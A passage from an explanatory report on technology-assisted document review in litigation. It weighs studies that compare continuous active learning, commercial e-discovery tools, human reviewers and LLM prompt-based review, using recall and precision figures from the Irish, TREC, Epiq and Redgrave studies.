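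Averaged over the ten topics, a relevant document cost 44% as much to find with CAL as with the commercial tool.

### How firm the figures are

The case settled before the barristers had finished the CAL reviews of topics 2, 6 and 10. They stopped while most of the documents they were seeing were still relevant, so CAL's precision on these topics is higher than it would have been if they had finished. Leaving out the three topics hardly changes the cost comparison, which becomes 43%. On topics 2 and 6, CAL had already found more relevant documents than the commercial tool's finished reviews, with about a third of the reading. The commercial tool's review of topic 3 also stopped slightly early.

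The settlement also left no resources to measure recall on topic 8, although the barristers had finished both reviews. Recall figures therefore exist for only six topics, and a second paper from the same team gives different values for some of them. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, reports recall of 0.89 and 0.88 for the two reviews on topic 3, where the first paper reports 0.87 and 0.69. On topic 1, it reports 0.83 and 0.73. Neither paper explains the change. Both show wide gaps on topics 5, 7 and 9, and most of the evidence on recall comes from these three topics.

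The order of the reviews is another weakness. The barristers used CAL first on five of the six topics with recall figures. The exception was topic 4, where the tools almost tied. If the barristers became stricter or less attentive the second time they reviewed a topic, the commercial tool's results would have been worse on the other five. But order probably doesn't explain everything, because on topic 8 the barristers used the commercial tool first and still marked more than five times as many documents relevant with CAL.

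Reviewers may have been too generous in marking some of those extra documents relevant. Harbison and colleagues observed that reviewers seemed more willing to accept borderline documents when CAL gave them batches rich in relevant ones. The blind sample guards against this in the recall figures, because the independent reviewer decided what counted as relevant, but it doesn't protect the precision and cost figures.

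CAL's inventors co-wrote the study with people who worked at Grant Thornton Ireland and carried out the document search for the side that wanted approval for CAL. The documents are confidential under the settlement, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The study is good evidence that two tools described as using continuous active learning can perform very differently when the same experienced lawyers use them. It is much weaker evidence about how CAL compares with commercial products in general, since it covers one case and one unnamed product.

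### What could have caused the gap

The learning algorithms are an unlikely cause. CAL used logistic regression and the commercial tool used a linear support vector machine, but swapping one for the other made little difference in Cormack and Grossman's 2014 simulations. George (2015) also found in *SMART Electronic Discovery* that the two gave similar results however he represented the documents. The commercial tool may have used very different features or settings, but these are trade secrets.

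The known difference between the tools is how they chose documents for review. CAL always showed the barristers the highest-scoring unread documents. The commercial tool filled 70% of its queue this way, 20% with documents that had middling scores, and 10% with random ones. The middling and random documents were meant to train the classifier on a wider range of material. CAL also trains on random documents, but reviewers don't have to read them.

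The extra 30% wastes reading time when relevant documents are rare. The tool also picks the random part regardless of earlier decisions, so a barrister who has rejected dozens of near-identical newsletters may keep being shown more of them. Harbison and colleagues noticed that low-scoring documents also seemed to make reviewers lose track of what counted as relevant. Inconsistent decisions would then give the classifier worse examples to learn from.

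The wasted reading could explain most of the precision gap on topic 1 but little of it on topic 5. Removing the extra documents would raise the commercial tool's precision the most if none of them were relevant. In that case, precision would rise from 0.38 to 0.54 on topic 1, close to CAL's 0.58, but only from 0.12 to 0.17 on topic 5, far below CAL's 0.48. Even the documents that the commercial tool ranked highest were mostly irrelevant on topic 5, so its classifier must have learned less than CAL's, or learned from worse labels.

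The shared stopping rule may also have hurt the commercial tool. A batch of 200 falls below the 5% limit when it contains fewer than ten relevant documents. Those documents could come from all 200 places with CAL, but had to come mainly from the 140 top-ranked places with the commercial tool, so a review could end while about 7% of the top-ranked documents were still relevant. This could explain some lost recall but hardly the gap on topic 5, where the barristers marked roughly 1,900 documents relevant with CAL and 350 with the commercial tool.

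Running the commercial tool again without the extra documents would have isolated the queue's effect, but the vendor made that possible only after the tests had ended.

### A fact about the tool, or a protocol built into it

There is a good case for blaming the tool. The same barristers used the same instructions, starting documents and stopping rule. They could not change the mixture of documents in the queue, and more training or closer supervision would not have enabled them to. Getting a different queue required buying a different product. Under the definition used here, a selection rule fixed by the program is part of the tool.

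But the same facts also support blaming the protocol. A rule for choosing documents can work with almost any classifier, and the commercial tool's rule mixed the three already tested in the 2014 simulations. On this reading, the Irish study is partly another comparison of protocols, and a vendor can fix the problem without inventing a better algorithm.

A software update can turn a fixed part of the tool into a workflow choice, as the documentation of one widely used product shows. Relativity's *Running Prioritized Review* describes a queue with the same 70/20/10 mixture as the Irish study, although the study does not name its product, so the match does not prove that it tested Relativity. An earlier version of the Relativity page offers no way to turn the extra documents off. The newer version describes a setting that includes them by default and that administrators can change at any time.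 The mixture is therefore now a workflow choice, even for a team that keeps the default only because it never opens the settings page.

The protocol explains a substantial part of the Irish results, but the evidence doesn't show how much. O'Halloran and colleagues conclude that lawyers and courts may undervalue the "science behind the black box". That conclusion is reasonable if the "black box" means the whole product, which is what the barristers used and what clients pay for, but it is too broad if it means the learning algorithm, because the selection rule, features and settings all differed at once.

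Relativity recommends keeping the extra documents in the mixture early on, so that the classifier does not become limited to a few familiar subjects. Random documents can reveal a type of relevant document that resembles none of the examples so far, such as the spreadsheets in Cormack and Grossman's imaginary collection. The Irish results show no sign of a benefit, since the commercial tool had lower recall on all six measured topics. But the study did not count how many types of relevant document each tool found, so it did not test this argument directly.

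The built-in mixture can also be hard to notice in a progress report. According to Relativity's *Review statistics*, the product's relevance rate covers only the top-ranked documents. Suppose a batch of 200 documents includes 140 top-ranked ones, and reviewers find 70 relevant documents, all among those 140. The report gives a relevance rate of 50%, although only 35% of the batch was relevant.

### Three products with and without their own rules

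Epiq's *Binary Bakeoff*, a study by a company that runs document reviews, tested what happens when people override the software's built-in rules for choosing training documents. It compared Brainspace, Relativity Active Learning and Reveal AI on about 1.48 million documents that lawyers had already reviewed by hand. About 9.6% were relevant. Each product began with the same 400 random documents and then chose more by its own rule, up to about 2,000. A consultant then repeated the training from the same 400 documents but personally chose the later ones.

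Epiq scored the products by *F*₂, a measure that combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) but gives recall more weight:

*F*₂ = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

| Product | Built-in rule | Consultant's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Brainspace | 51% | 63% |
| Relativity Active Learning | 45% | 62% |
| Reveal AI | 36% | 64% |

At Epiq's target of 75% recall, these scores correspond to precision of about 22%, 18% and 12% with the built-in rules, and between 36% and 41% with the consultant's choices. The gap between the best and worst products shrinks from 15 *F*₂ points to three, and Reveal AI moves from last place to first. The large differences between the products therefore seem to come mainly from how they chose training documents, and much less from how their classifiers learned.

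Epiq concludes that the consultant matters more than the tool, but it sells consultants' services, and its test favoured the consultant in some ways. The consultant could check scores on a control set of 3,000 documents while deciding what to add, and the final results came from the same set. Epiq tested only one collection and does not disclose how the consultant chose documents. Relativity's tool reached the target only after 3,712 training documents, well over the limit. With its built-in rule, the tool had nearly matched Brainspace's 51% after 3,400 documents, so part of its apparent gain came from extra labels.

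Even so, the result fits the Irish study. In both, products with broadly similar learning methods gave very different results when they chose documents by their own rules. If a firm buys software for its classifier without examining how the software selects documents, the selection rule may be the source of most of the benefit or trouble the firm gets.

### Algorithms that start behind

Some classifiers perform so poorly that choosing one matters more than any fine adjustment to the selection rule. Grossman and Cormack single out nearest-neighbour methods applied to latent features. They describe this combination as common in legal products and much less effective than logistic regression or a support vector machine.

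Latent features are combinations of words that software finds from patterns across the collection. Latent semantic analysis, the best-known technique, condenses thousands of words into a much smaller set of "concepts". Two documents can then be close together even if one uses "dismissal" and the other "redundancy". A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new document the label of the closest labelled example.

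The method is easy to explain to a judge, but it uses the examples poorly. Unlike logistic regression, it does not learn which features matter, so a long disclaimer shared by two emails can count for more than the sentence that makes one of them relevant. One wrong label can also spread to every document closest to the mislabelled example.

George's experiments suggest that the copying step causes the problem. On newsgroup posts, a version of nearest neighbour that uses several neighbours did poorly with every type of feature he tried, but latent semantic features worked well with logistic regression or a support vector machine. Buyers therefore have no reason to reject a product just because it analyses "concepts", but they need to know how it uses them.

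George used the algorithms' default settings and ordinary training and test sets, and did not compare training protocols. The claim that nearest neighbour would fail under any protocol is therefore an inference. It is plausible because CAL uses the classifier's ranking to choose its next examples, so a poor ranking would give it poor examples as well as poor results.

A weak algorithm can also shape the workflow long after better ones are available. According to Grossman and Cormack, the failings of nearest neighbour gave rise to several familiar beliefs, including that a senior lawyer must handpick the training set, that a few wrong labels will ruin a review, and that the software cannot handle spreadsheets. A firm with a better classifier may still be paying for precautions based on these beliefs.

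The Irish team tested the belief about spreadsheets. *Three New TAR Articles from Grossman, Cormack & Grant Thornton Ireland* (Austin, 2024) reprints the summary of their separate study, which adapted CAL with features borrowed from spam filtering. The team reports satisfactory results on Excel spreadsheets and on badly scanned text with an estimated error rate of 30% to 50%. Lawyers usually read such documents one by one. This is perhaps the clearest benefit of better software, because no instruction to reviewers could make a classifier work on garbled text if its features depended on correctly spelled words.

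### What "TAR 2.0" tells a buyer

Buyers can learn little about this from product labels. The industry usually calls continuous active learning "TAR 2.0", while "TAR 1.0" covers both simple active and simple passive learning, although the two performed very differently in the 2014 simulations. Grossman and Cormack describe how vendors renamed existing search and analytics products "TAR" after a 2011 study found that two methods could match manual review. Most of the other methods tested in the same exercise had done worse. Vendors later adopted the label "TAR 2.0", or used two of the three words in "continuous active learning". As of June 2020, Grossman and Cormack knew of no independent evaluation of these newer products.

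The older term "predictive coding" is just as loose. ComplexDiscovery's *Predictive Coding One-Question Provider Implementation Survey* (2013) offered vendors a list of technologies that included nearest neighbour, latent semantic analysis, active learning and relevance feedback. The first is a classifier, the second creates features, and the last two are ways of choosing documents. A product could use several at once, and naming one would not tell a reader which others it used. Later products differ in how they train. Everlaw's *A Beginner's Guide to Predictive Coding* describes a regression-based system that learns from review work as it happens. Microsoft's *Learn about predictive coding in eDiscovery (Premium) (preview)* describes separate rounds of training that continue until the model stabilises, which is closer to the two-phase workflows of TAR 1.0.

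A new name doesn't always mean a new kind of algorithm either. The "integrative learning classifier" in Relativity's *Review Center* is a support vector machine, the same general type that Cormack and Grossman used in 2014. The algorithm may also change while the name stays the same, since Relativity advertises that it can add better algorithms to the product as it develops them. Buyers face the same problem with the Irish vendor, which later changed its queue. The recall of 24% on topic 5 applies to the version the barristers used, and nobody has published a comparable test of the later version.

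## What operators and reviewers add or lose

Epiq's consultant got better results by choosing the training documents personally. Choosing documents is part of steering the search, which also includes deciding where to start and when to stop. People also label the examples the classifier learns from and usually decide which documents go to the other side.

Under CAL, a reviewer who marks a document "not relevant" both trains the classifier and keeps that document out of the production. A wrong decision usually does little harm to the classifier, but it means a relevant document isn't produced.

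### Two teams that beat manual review

The best-known evidence that skilled operators matter comes from the 2009 legal exercise at TREC. The organisers wrote a fictional complaint and seven document requests, and eleven teams searched the Enron emails using any mix of software and human work. For each request, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority answered the teams' questions and later ruled on disputed documents.

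To score the teams, volunteer law students or lawyers from review companies judged a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. Teams could appeal these judgments to the Topic Authority, whose ruling was final. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) used the judgments made before any appeals to estimate how a manual review of the whole collection would have turned out. It compared this estimate with the results of two teams, the company H5 and the University of Waterloo, whose entry Cormack ran.

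| Request | Team | Team recall | Manual recall | Team precision | Manual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201, prepay transactions | Waterloo | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| 202, off-balance-sheet accounting | Waterloo | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| 203, financial forecasts | Waterloo | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| 204, document destruction | H5 | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
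| 207, fantasy football | Waterloo | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |

The teams read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection per request. They had far higher precision than manual review on four requests, but clearly higher recall on only two, those about financial forecasts and document destruction. Their average recall was 77%, compared with 59% for manual review, but this difference could be due to chance.

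The rarity of relevant documents explains much of the students' 5% precision on request 201, which might otherwise suggest gross carelessness. Only about 0.3% of the collection was relevant, so wrongly accepting about 4% of the irrelevant documents was enough to make the errors far outnumber the correct selections.

Most other teams did less well. They submitted twelve more sets of results for these five requests, and eleven had lower recall than the manual reviewers, according to figures reprinted by Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020), in *Humans Against the Machines*. The comparison is kinder to them on *F*₁, which gives recall (*R*) and precision (*P*) equal weight:

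*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Six of the twelve beat manual review on this measure, mostly because manual review had such low precision. Grossman and Cormack chose H5 and Waterloo as the teams most likely to show that technology-assisted review could improve on manual review, and they adjusted their significance tests to account for that choice. Their study therefore shows what technology-assisted review could achieve, but it doesn't establish what results a client could expect from hiring one of the eleven teams.

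It is hard to say how much of the two teams' success came from their people. Waterloo's team spent 76 hours searching for and judging about 12,500 documents across its four requests. It then spent 42 hours judging about 50,000 documents with the classifier's help, at roughly three seconds each, and a person read every document it submitted. H5's staff reviewed 20,000 documents for one request, but the company declined to disclose the hours. Waterloo's scores don't separate the effects of steering, labelling and final decisions.

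Recall can vary widely with the request. Another team, listed as CB, reached 77% recall on fantasy football but only about 20% on requests 201 and 204. CB also submitted results for request 206 at low, medium and high levels of effort, but teams appealed too few judgments on that request for the scores to reliably show what extra human work adds.

Keeling and colleagues, a group of lawyers and consultants, argue that the scoring favoured the teams. The Topic Authorities knew that every appeal came from a team, the manual reviewers could not reply, and the teams won about 90% of their appeals. That success rate could reflect bias, but it would also be high if the manual reviewers had made many plain mistakes.

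The manual review may also have been poorly supervised. When William Webber excluded reviewers whose share of documents marked relevant was far from the median, the manual results generally improved on all but one request. A better-run manual team would probably have narrowed the gap.

### Expert steering against an automatic baseline

TREC's Total Recall exercises in 2015 and 2016 came closer to isolating the value of steering, because a server returned the official label for each document as soon as a team submitted it. Automatic entries ran without human help, while people could intervene in manual entries however they liked. The coordinators, who included Cormack and Grossman, also supplied an automatic baseline that used CAL.

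*TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2016) reports results for 34 topics in 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor. Two commercial teams, the e-Discovery Team and catres, guided their searches manually. Three academic teams, SFSU, UW and IMS, submitted automatic entries.

The table gives average recall after a team had submitted *R*, 2*R* and 4*R* documents, where *R* is the number of relevant documents for the topic. The last column gives recall at the point where the team said it would have stopped. If a team submitted several entries, the table shows the one with the highest recall after *R* documents.

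| Entry | Steering | *R* | 2*R* | 4*R* | At chosen stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Automatic | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SFSU | Automatic | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| UW | Automatic | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| e-Discovery Team | Manual | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| catres | Manual | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| IMS | Automatic | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The e-Discovery Team nearly matched the baseline at first, and the gap of 0.04 after *R* documents could have been due to chance. The team then fell behind as the remaining relevant documents became harder to find. Both manual teams also chose to stop at much lower recall. They may have judged proportionate effort differently, since the rules asked only for a "reasonable" result.

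The e-Discovery Team also had a head start because it read documents without submitting them, although the rules required teams to submit every document they read. On a topic about a Bacardi trademark dispute, it read 83 documents and submitted only the 38 it thought relevant. Those included 33 of the topic's 38 relevant documents, while the baseline had found 37 after 83 submissions. When Grossman and colleagues later rechecked the results, they allowed the other entries the same amount of prior reading. The baseline's average recall rose to 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the e-Discovery Team, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

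No entry in either year, manual or automatic, consistently found more with less effort than the baseline. SFSU had a tiny edge on the Bush emails but not on the other 2016 collections, and its software took more than ten times as long to run. The poor results from IMS show that removing people doesn't help by itself. SFSU and UW had built their systems on the baseline, so automation's success here came largely from one method.

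Ralph Losey, a lawyer and first author on the e-Discovery Team's report, is a prominent advocate of skilled operators. Keeling and colleagues cite him when they argue that the 2011 study provides no evidence of what the best lawyers could do. After the 2016 exercise, his team argued that the official judgments were flawed and scored its work against its own corrected set. When Grossman and colleagues used that set, with the adjustment for prior reading, the baseline lost its clear lead but still scored 0.74 to the team's 0.73.

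Supporters of human steering also argue that high overall recall can hide a failure to find important documents or unusual kinds of document. To test this, the official assessors marked the "key" documents and sorted the relevant ones into 348 folders by subject. After 4*R* submissions, the baseline had found 98% of the key documents, and each manual team had found 90%. Average recall across the folders was 95% for the baseline, 84% for the e-Discovery Team and 82% for catres. Small folders counted as much as large ones in this average, so the result is some evidence against blind spots in CAL. It cannot rule out blind spots for kinds of document that the assessors never found.

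Keeling and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a real lawsuit, arguing that software cannot reliably identify the documents that matter most. Their classifier scored 590 of 1,015 deposition exhibits above 90 out of 100, but the other 425 scored lower, one of them only 1.31. However, the classifier was trained to recognise relevance, not importance, and a document scoring below 90 could still have been above the cut-off for review. The results are evidence that relevance scores are a poor way to pick exhibits, but they can't be used to work out how many exhibits the process would have missed.

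The Total Recall results have two limits. The server's labels always matched the official standard, so an operator's understanding of the case could not improve them. The coordinators also invented the baseline and used similar methods when they helped select documents for judgment, so relevant documents found by other methods might have gone unjudged. Cormack checked this by reviewing a sample of catres's documents without knowing which the assessors had judged. He considered 10% of the unjudged documents relevant, compared with 79% of the judged ones, so the missing judgments probably did not decide the ranking.

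Epiq's consultant improved the results of all three products, while the TREC experts could not beat the baseline. This is probably because expert steering helps most when the software chooses documents badly. Even with a good selection rule, a person may be needed to notice a failed start.

A 2013 study by the Electronic Discovery Institute and Oracle adds little to this comparison. The organisers at first released only rankings, which don't show how far the best provider was ahead of the worst. One participant saw no link between cost and accuracy. That is a reason to doubt that paying more gets better operators, but it doesn't separate the effect of the operators from the effect of their software.

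### How often competent reviewers disagree

Researchers often measure how much two reviewers agree by overlap, the number of documents that both call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. If each reviewer marks 100 documents relevant and 60 of those documents are the same for both, the overlap is 60 out of 140, or 43%. The measure ignores documents that both reject, because counting them would make agreement look high whenever most of the collection is irrelevant.

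| Who judged the documents | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Pairs of professional assessors at an earlier TREC | 42–49% |
| Two teams re-reviewing the Verizon documents | 28% |
| Either Verizon team and the original review | 16% |
| One archivist, at least two years apart | 60–81% |

The two Verizon teams agreed on about 70% of the 5,000 documents they reviewed, but mostly on documents that both rejected. Even one person's judgments change over time. Roger Christman, an archivist for the state of Virginia, had sorted 401,960 emails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration. For *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017), he judged a sample again without seeing his earlier decisions. His old and new judgments overlapped by 81% for emails covered by a legal hold after the Virginia Tech shooting, but by only 60% for emails that counted as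 archival records.

These differences could come from reasonable disagreement or from mistakes, a question Grossman and Cormack also take up in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*. In their 2011 study, they examined 211 documents that professional reviewers had rejected but that H5 or Waterloo and the Topic Authority considered relevant. They classed 65% of the rejections as plain errors. One reviewer, for example, had rejected an email about shredding as irrelevant to document destruction. Another 31% came from misreading the instructions. The Topic Authority had counted automatic warnings about full mailboxes as relevant, for instance, because they told employees to delete messages. The remaining 4% were open to argument.

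Grossman and Cormack made these classifications themselves, and their sample left out documents on which the Topic Authority had sided with the reviewers, so 4% probably understates real ambiguity. The distinction is still useful to anyone managing a review. A second look can catch an overlooked email about shredding, and a clearer instruction can settle how to treat mailbox warnings, but neither will make two lawyers agree about a borderline document.

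### Why mistakes in labelling often cost little

In their 2017 study, Cormack and Grossman also tested how well CAL works when the reviewer's labels may be wrong. They used 49 topics from an earlier TREC exercise, in which three assessors had judged the same documents. One assessor's judgments served as the gold standard, and the simulation used each of the other two assessors in turn as the reviewer.

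On one topic, the first reviewer would have found only 34% of the relevant documents by reading the whole collection, and the second would have found 59%. Yet the software showed both reviewers relevant documents at almost the same rate. Averaged over all topics and both reviewers, the software had shown them 94% of the relevant documents when it stopped, and they had read about 4% of the collection.

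The classifier can tolerate such mistakes because it learns from many examples. If a reviewer wrongly rejects one email about a contract, the software can still learn which words matter from other emails about the contract. The wrong label makes those words count for slightly less, but similar documents will usually still rank high enough to reach the reviewer.

Webber and Pickens (2013), in *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*, found that when someone other than the authority on relevance had trained the classifier, people had to read about 25% more documents to find the same number of relevant ones. That could add weeks to a large review, but it is small compared with the extra work that random training caused in most of the 2014 simulations.

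The two findings may conflict less than they appear to. Cormack and Grossman's software kept going until relevant documents had become scarce, so with a poorer ranking, many documents could be found later rather than missed. A poorer ranking would do more harm in a review that stopped early or let the classifier make the final decisions.

Consistent misunderstandings are more dangerous than scattered mistakes. If every reviewer believes that children's football falls outside a request about football, they will label those documents irrelevant and the classifier will learn to exclude them. Mistakes also matter more at the start of training, when the software may have only two or three relevant examples and one wrong label can remove a large share of them.

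### Why mistakes in the final decision cost more

The table shows the same simulation's results when the reviewer also makes the final decisions, averaged over the 49 topics and two reviewers.

| What counts as found | Recall | Precision | Documents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents accepted after reading the whole collection | 0.57 | 0.69 | 567,528 |
| Everything CAL showed the reviewer | 0.94 | 0.06 | 22,911 |
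| Only what the reviewer accepted | 0.55 | 0.81 | 22,911 |
| The reviewer's decisions after a second assessor's check | 0.64 | 0.82 | 23,662 |

The reviewers saw 94% of the relevant documents but kept only 55%. Their labels were good enough for the software to find the other 39%, which they then rejected. Better software could hardly have helped, because the reviewers had already seen these documents. The contract lawyers in the opioid litigation also limited recall by rejecting relevant documents.

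Handing over everything the software had shown them would not have been a sensible alternative. At 6% precision, the other side would have received roughly sixteen irrelevant documents for every relevant one, so a person or another program still had to separate them.

The last row of the table shows a partial remedy that takes little extra reviewing. The software located the "knee", the point in the review where relevant documents began to thin out sharply. It treated documents shown before the knee as probably relevant and those after it as probably irrelevant. A second assessor settled only the cases where the first reviewer disagreed with this prediction. This added about 750 judgments per topic, or 3% more reading, and raised recall from 0.55 to 0.64 without lowering precision. The second assessor did not need to be better than the first, because they rechecked the documents where a mistake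 was most likely.

The benefit was smaller for Christman, the Virginia archivist, because his recall was already high. His original review averaged 95% recall and 83% precision over three tasks. CAL with a second check would have given 93% recall and 88% precision with less than half the reading, and the difference in recall could be due to chance. Christman also helped to set the gold standard by resolving cases where his own earlier judgments disagreed, so his scores partly measure how consistent he was with himself.

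### What final review changed in one large matter

Keeling and colleagues (2020) studied final decisions in a real matter with more than 10 million documents. They set a cut-off score at which the classifier had found an estimated 75% of the relevant documents, and lawyers reviewed the documents above it. Subject experts rechecked a random sample of 1,602 of these without seeing the lawyers' decisions. Keeling and colleagues reported that the lawyers had raised precision from 80.69% to 96.4% while lowering recall by only 2.67 percentage points.

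In a reply, *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) showed that these figures could not be right. The original table gave the experts' judgments on the 218 documents the lawyers had rejected, but not on the 1,384 they had accepted. The 96.4% appears to be 100% minus 3.56%, the share of the sample that the lawyers had wrongly rejected (57 documents). But precision depends on how many of the accepted documents were irrelevant. Grossman and Cormack inferred the missing numbers and estimated precision at 89.31% and recall at 71.69%.

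Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) acknowledged the error in a second article titled *Humans Against the Machines* and published the missing judgments.

| Lawyers' decision | Experts: relevant | Experts: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,190 | 194 | 1,384 |
| Rejected | 57 | 161 | 218 |
| Total | 1,247 | 355 | 1,602 |

Without the lawyers' review, precision would have been 77.84% (1,247 of 1,602). The review raised it to 85.98% (1,190 of 1,384) but lowered recall from an assumed 75% to 71.57% (75% × 1,190/1,247). These figures replace both the original claim and Grossman and Cormack's estimate.

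The lawyers removed 161 of the 355 irrelevant documents (45%), but also 57 of the 1,247 relevant ones (4.6%). Keeling and colleagues stress that this kept hundreds of thousands of irrelevant documents out of the production. Scaled up in the same way, it also kept out about 118,000 relevant ones, given their estimate of 3.4 million in the collection.

Whether this was an improvement depends on the weight given to recall. Keeling and colleagues point out that *F*₁ rose from 0.764 to 0.782, but their first article had called recall the more important measure for attorneys, regulators and courts. *F*₂, the measure Epiq used, gives recall more weight, and it fell from 0.756 to 0.741. The party handing over the documents has good reason to value the extra precision, but the party receiving them may care more about the 118,000 documents it won't get.

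Keeling and colleagues report that the complete production reached 92.7% recall, partly because it included relevant attachments and other related documents that had scored below the cut-off. They estimated how many relevant documents remained among those left out of the review, and counted all other relevant documents as produced. The 92.7% therefore seems to include relevant documents that the lawyers had wrongly rejected. Subtracting about 118,000 of them would lower recall to roughly 89%.

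Grossman and Cormack also object that the experiment compared a classifier alone with a classifier followed by human review, so it could not show that people are better than software. It covered only one matter, and the 2020 article gave no margins of error. The experiment is still useful evidence about the final decision, because it added human review while keeping the classifier and the documents the same.

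That pass is also meant to catch sensitive material, and neither recall nor precision measures how well it does so. A relevant document may contain legal advice, a trade secret or someone's medical history, and a classifier trained only on relevance doesn't check for these. In a 2012 survey cited by Keeling and colleagues, 66% of respondents from top law firms and companies' legal departments said the risk of accidental disclosure would inhibit their use of predictive coding. A firm could keep a human check for such material without letting the same reviewers overrule the classifier on relevance.

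If reviewers have the final say on relevance, their rejections are a good place to look for mistakes. In the 1,602-document sample, a second reader would have had to check only the 218 rejected documents (about 14%), of which roughly one in four was relevant.

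## What happens when prompts replace training examples

Lawyers can now give a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, a written description of what makes a document relevant instead of labelled examples. The results then depend on how well someone writes the description and what people do with the model's answers.

### From a written definition to a label

Large reviews usually have a review protocol, a guide to what human reviewers should count as relevant. In *Beyond the Bar*, Omrani, Yang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could work from the same guide in a live lawsuit. Their program copied parts of the protocol into a prompt, the model's written instructions. These parts defined relevance, described the issues and named the important people and terms. The prompt has to supply these details because, as National Law Review's *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?*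 points out, the right answer depends on facts specific to the case. The program left out the instructions on privilege and redaction, which people can easily ignore but which may confuse a model.

The program sent the model one document at a time, always with the same prompt. The model had to pick out passages that suggested relevance, give reasons for and against, and then score the document. Relativity's product aiR for Review works in much the same way. It scores documents from 4 (highly relevant) to 1 (not relevant), with 2 for borderline documents and 0 for junk such as empty files. The lawyers decide whether to treat borderline documents as relevant.

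According to Relativity's *aiR for Review*, the model evaluates each document independently and does not learn from earlier ones. In continuous active learning (CAL), the ranking changes as soon as a reviewer marks an unexpected kind of document as relevant. In a prompt-based review, somebody has to notice the new kind of document and rewrite the prompt before it affects the results.

According to WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026), courts will probably treat prompt-based review as a new form of technology-assisted review. But using prompts instead of training examples changes what counts as the tool and what counts as the workflow. The tool includes the model and the vendor's built-in instructions, while the workflow includes how the lawyers define relevance and treat borderline documents.

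### Who does the work that labelling used to do

In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and two colleagues describe how a prompt is developed. All four work at Redgrave, a US law firm that specialises in discovery, and they used aiR on documents from a client's closed regulatory matter. The final version is in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026) issue.

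The Redgrave lawyers drafted the prompt from the original review protocol and tried it on 50 documents. The tool's labels differed from the original reviewers' on six of them. Two managers from the original review agreed with the tool's label on five of the six, and found that all eight documents the tool had labeled borderline were irrelevant. The tool was treating certain industry terms as signs of relevance in themselves, so the lawyers reworded a sentence in the prompt and added that those terms were not enough. On another 50 documents, the labels differed on ten, and the managers agreed with the tool's label on four. The lawyers then made one more change because the tool was relying too much on a single keyword.

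Human judgments on examples are still necessary, but they now test the definition in the prompt instead of training a classifier. The operator has to work out which words led to a mistake and change them without causing new ones, which takes knowledge of the case and some skill in drafting. A badly worded definition is also riskier than scattered labelling mistakes, which usually do a classifier little harm, because it affects every document in the same way.

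Preparing prompts can take a long time. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes a review of about 500,000 documents in which one lawyer spent nearly two weeks working out how various outside organisations affected privilege. The firm compared this to the time an expert spends training a TAR model. A practitioner writing on Conventus Law logged 1.5 hours for the first draft of a relevance prompt, and warned that with fewer than 1,000 documents, the time saved may not make up for the work of revising and validating the prompt.

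A prompt can also fit its test documents too closely. EDRM's *Practical Testing for Effectively Organizing Documents with GenAI Review* describes a project that began with 10 to 15 examples per issue, chosen by an expert. eDiscovery Today's *Effectively Organizing Documents with GenAI* (2025) recounts that the team used a second set to check whether the system had learned the concept or only memorised the examples, and a third to see how it would perform in practice. The prompts went through four rounds. Late additions to the collection cause a related problem, since a prompt tested on the old documents may not suit the new ones. Relativity therefore advises settling the review set earlier than CAL requires.

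Once the prompt is ready, generative review usually costs less per document than on-site review by attorneys. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both methods per document put generative review in a lower price band.

### The Redgrave study

In June 2026, Redgrave published a comparison of aiR with active learning on 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. The first author, Robert Keeling, had defended human review against Grossman and Cormack in 2020. The definition of relevance was deliberately difficult. A document about selling opioids counted as relevant only if it contained evidence that someone had followed, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances.

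One arm of the study used aiR with prompts written for the case, and treated the documents it selected as the result. The other used Relativity's active-learning product with a 24-person team of contract lawyers, who made the final decision on each document. *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), from the review company Cimplifi, says that the company ran the second arm under Redgrave's supervision and that the reviewers did not know they were in a study.

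An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either arm's decisions, and found 73 relevant. The table gives the results measured against those judgments, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | aiR | Active learning with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

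In the sample, these percentages correspond to 64 relevant documents among 224 that aiR selected, and 47 among 120 that the reviewers accepted.

The publicity credited the software. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises that aiR can cut review hours by 98%, and the Redgrave lawyers titled an article *Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert*. Their more detailed accounts are more careful. In *Results Are In*, Keeling writes that the quality of a review depends on the data, protocol, workflow, validation and people. According to Legal IT Insider, the working paper also states that the 64% figure applies to this team and set-up, not to active learning in general.

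### Four results instead of two

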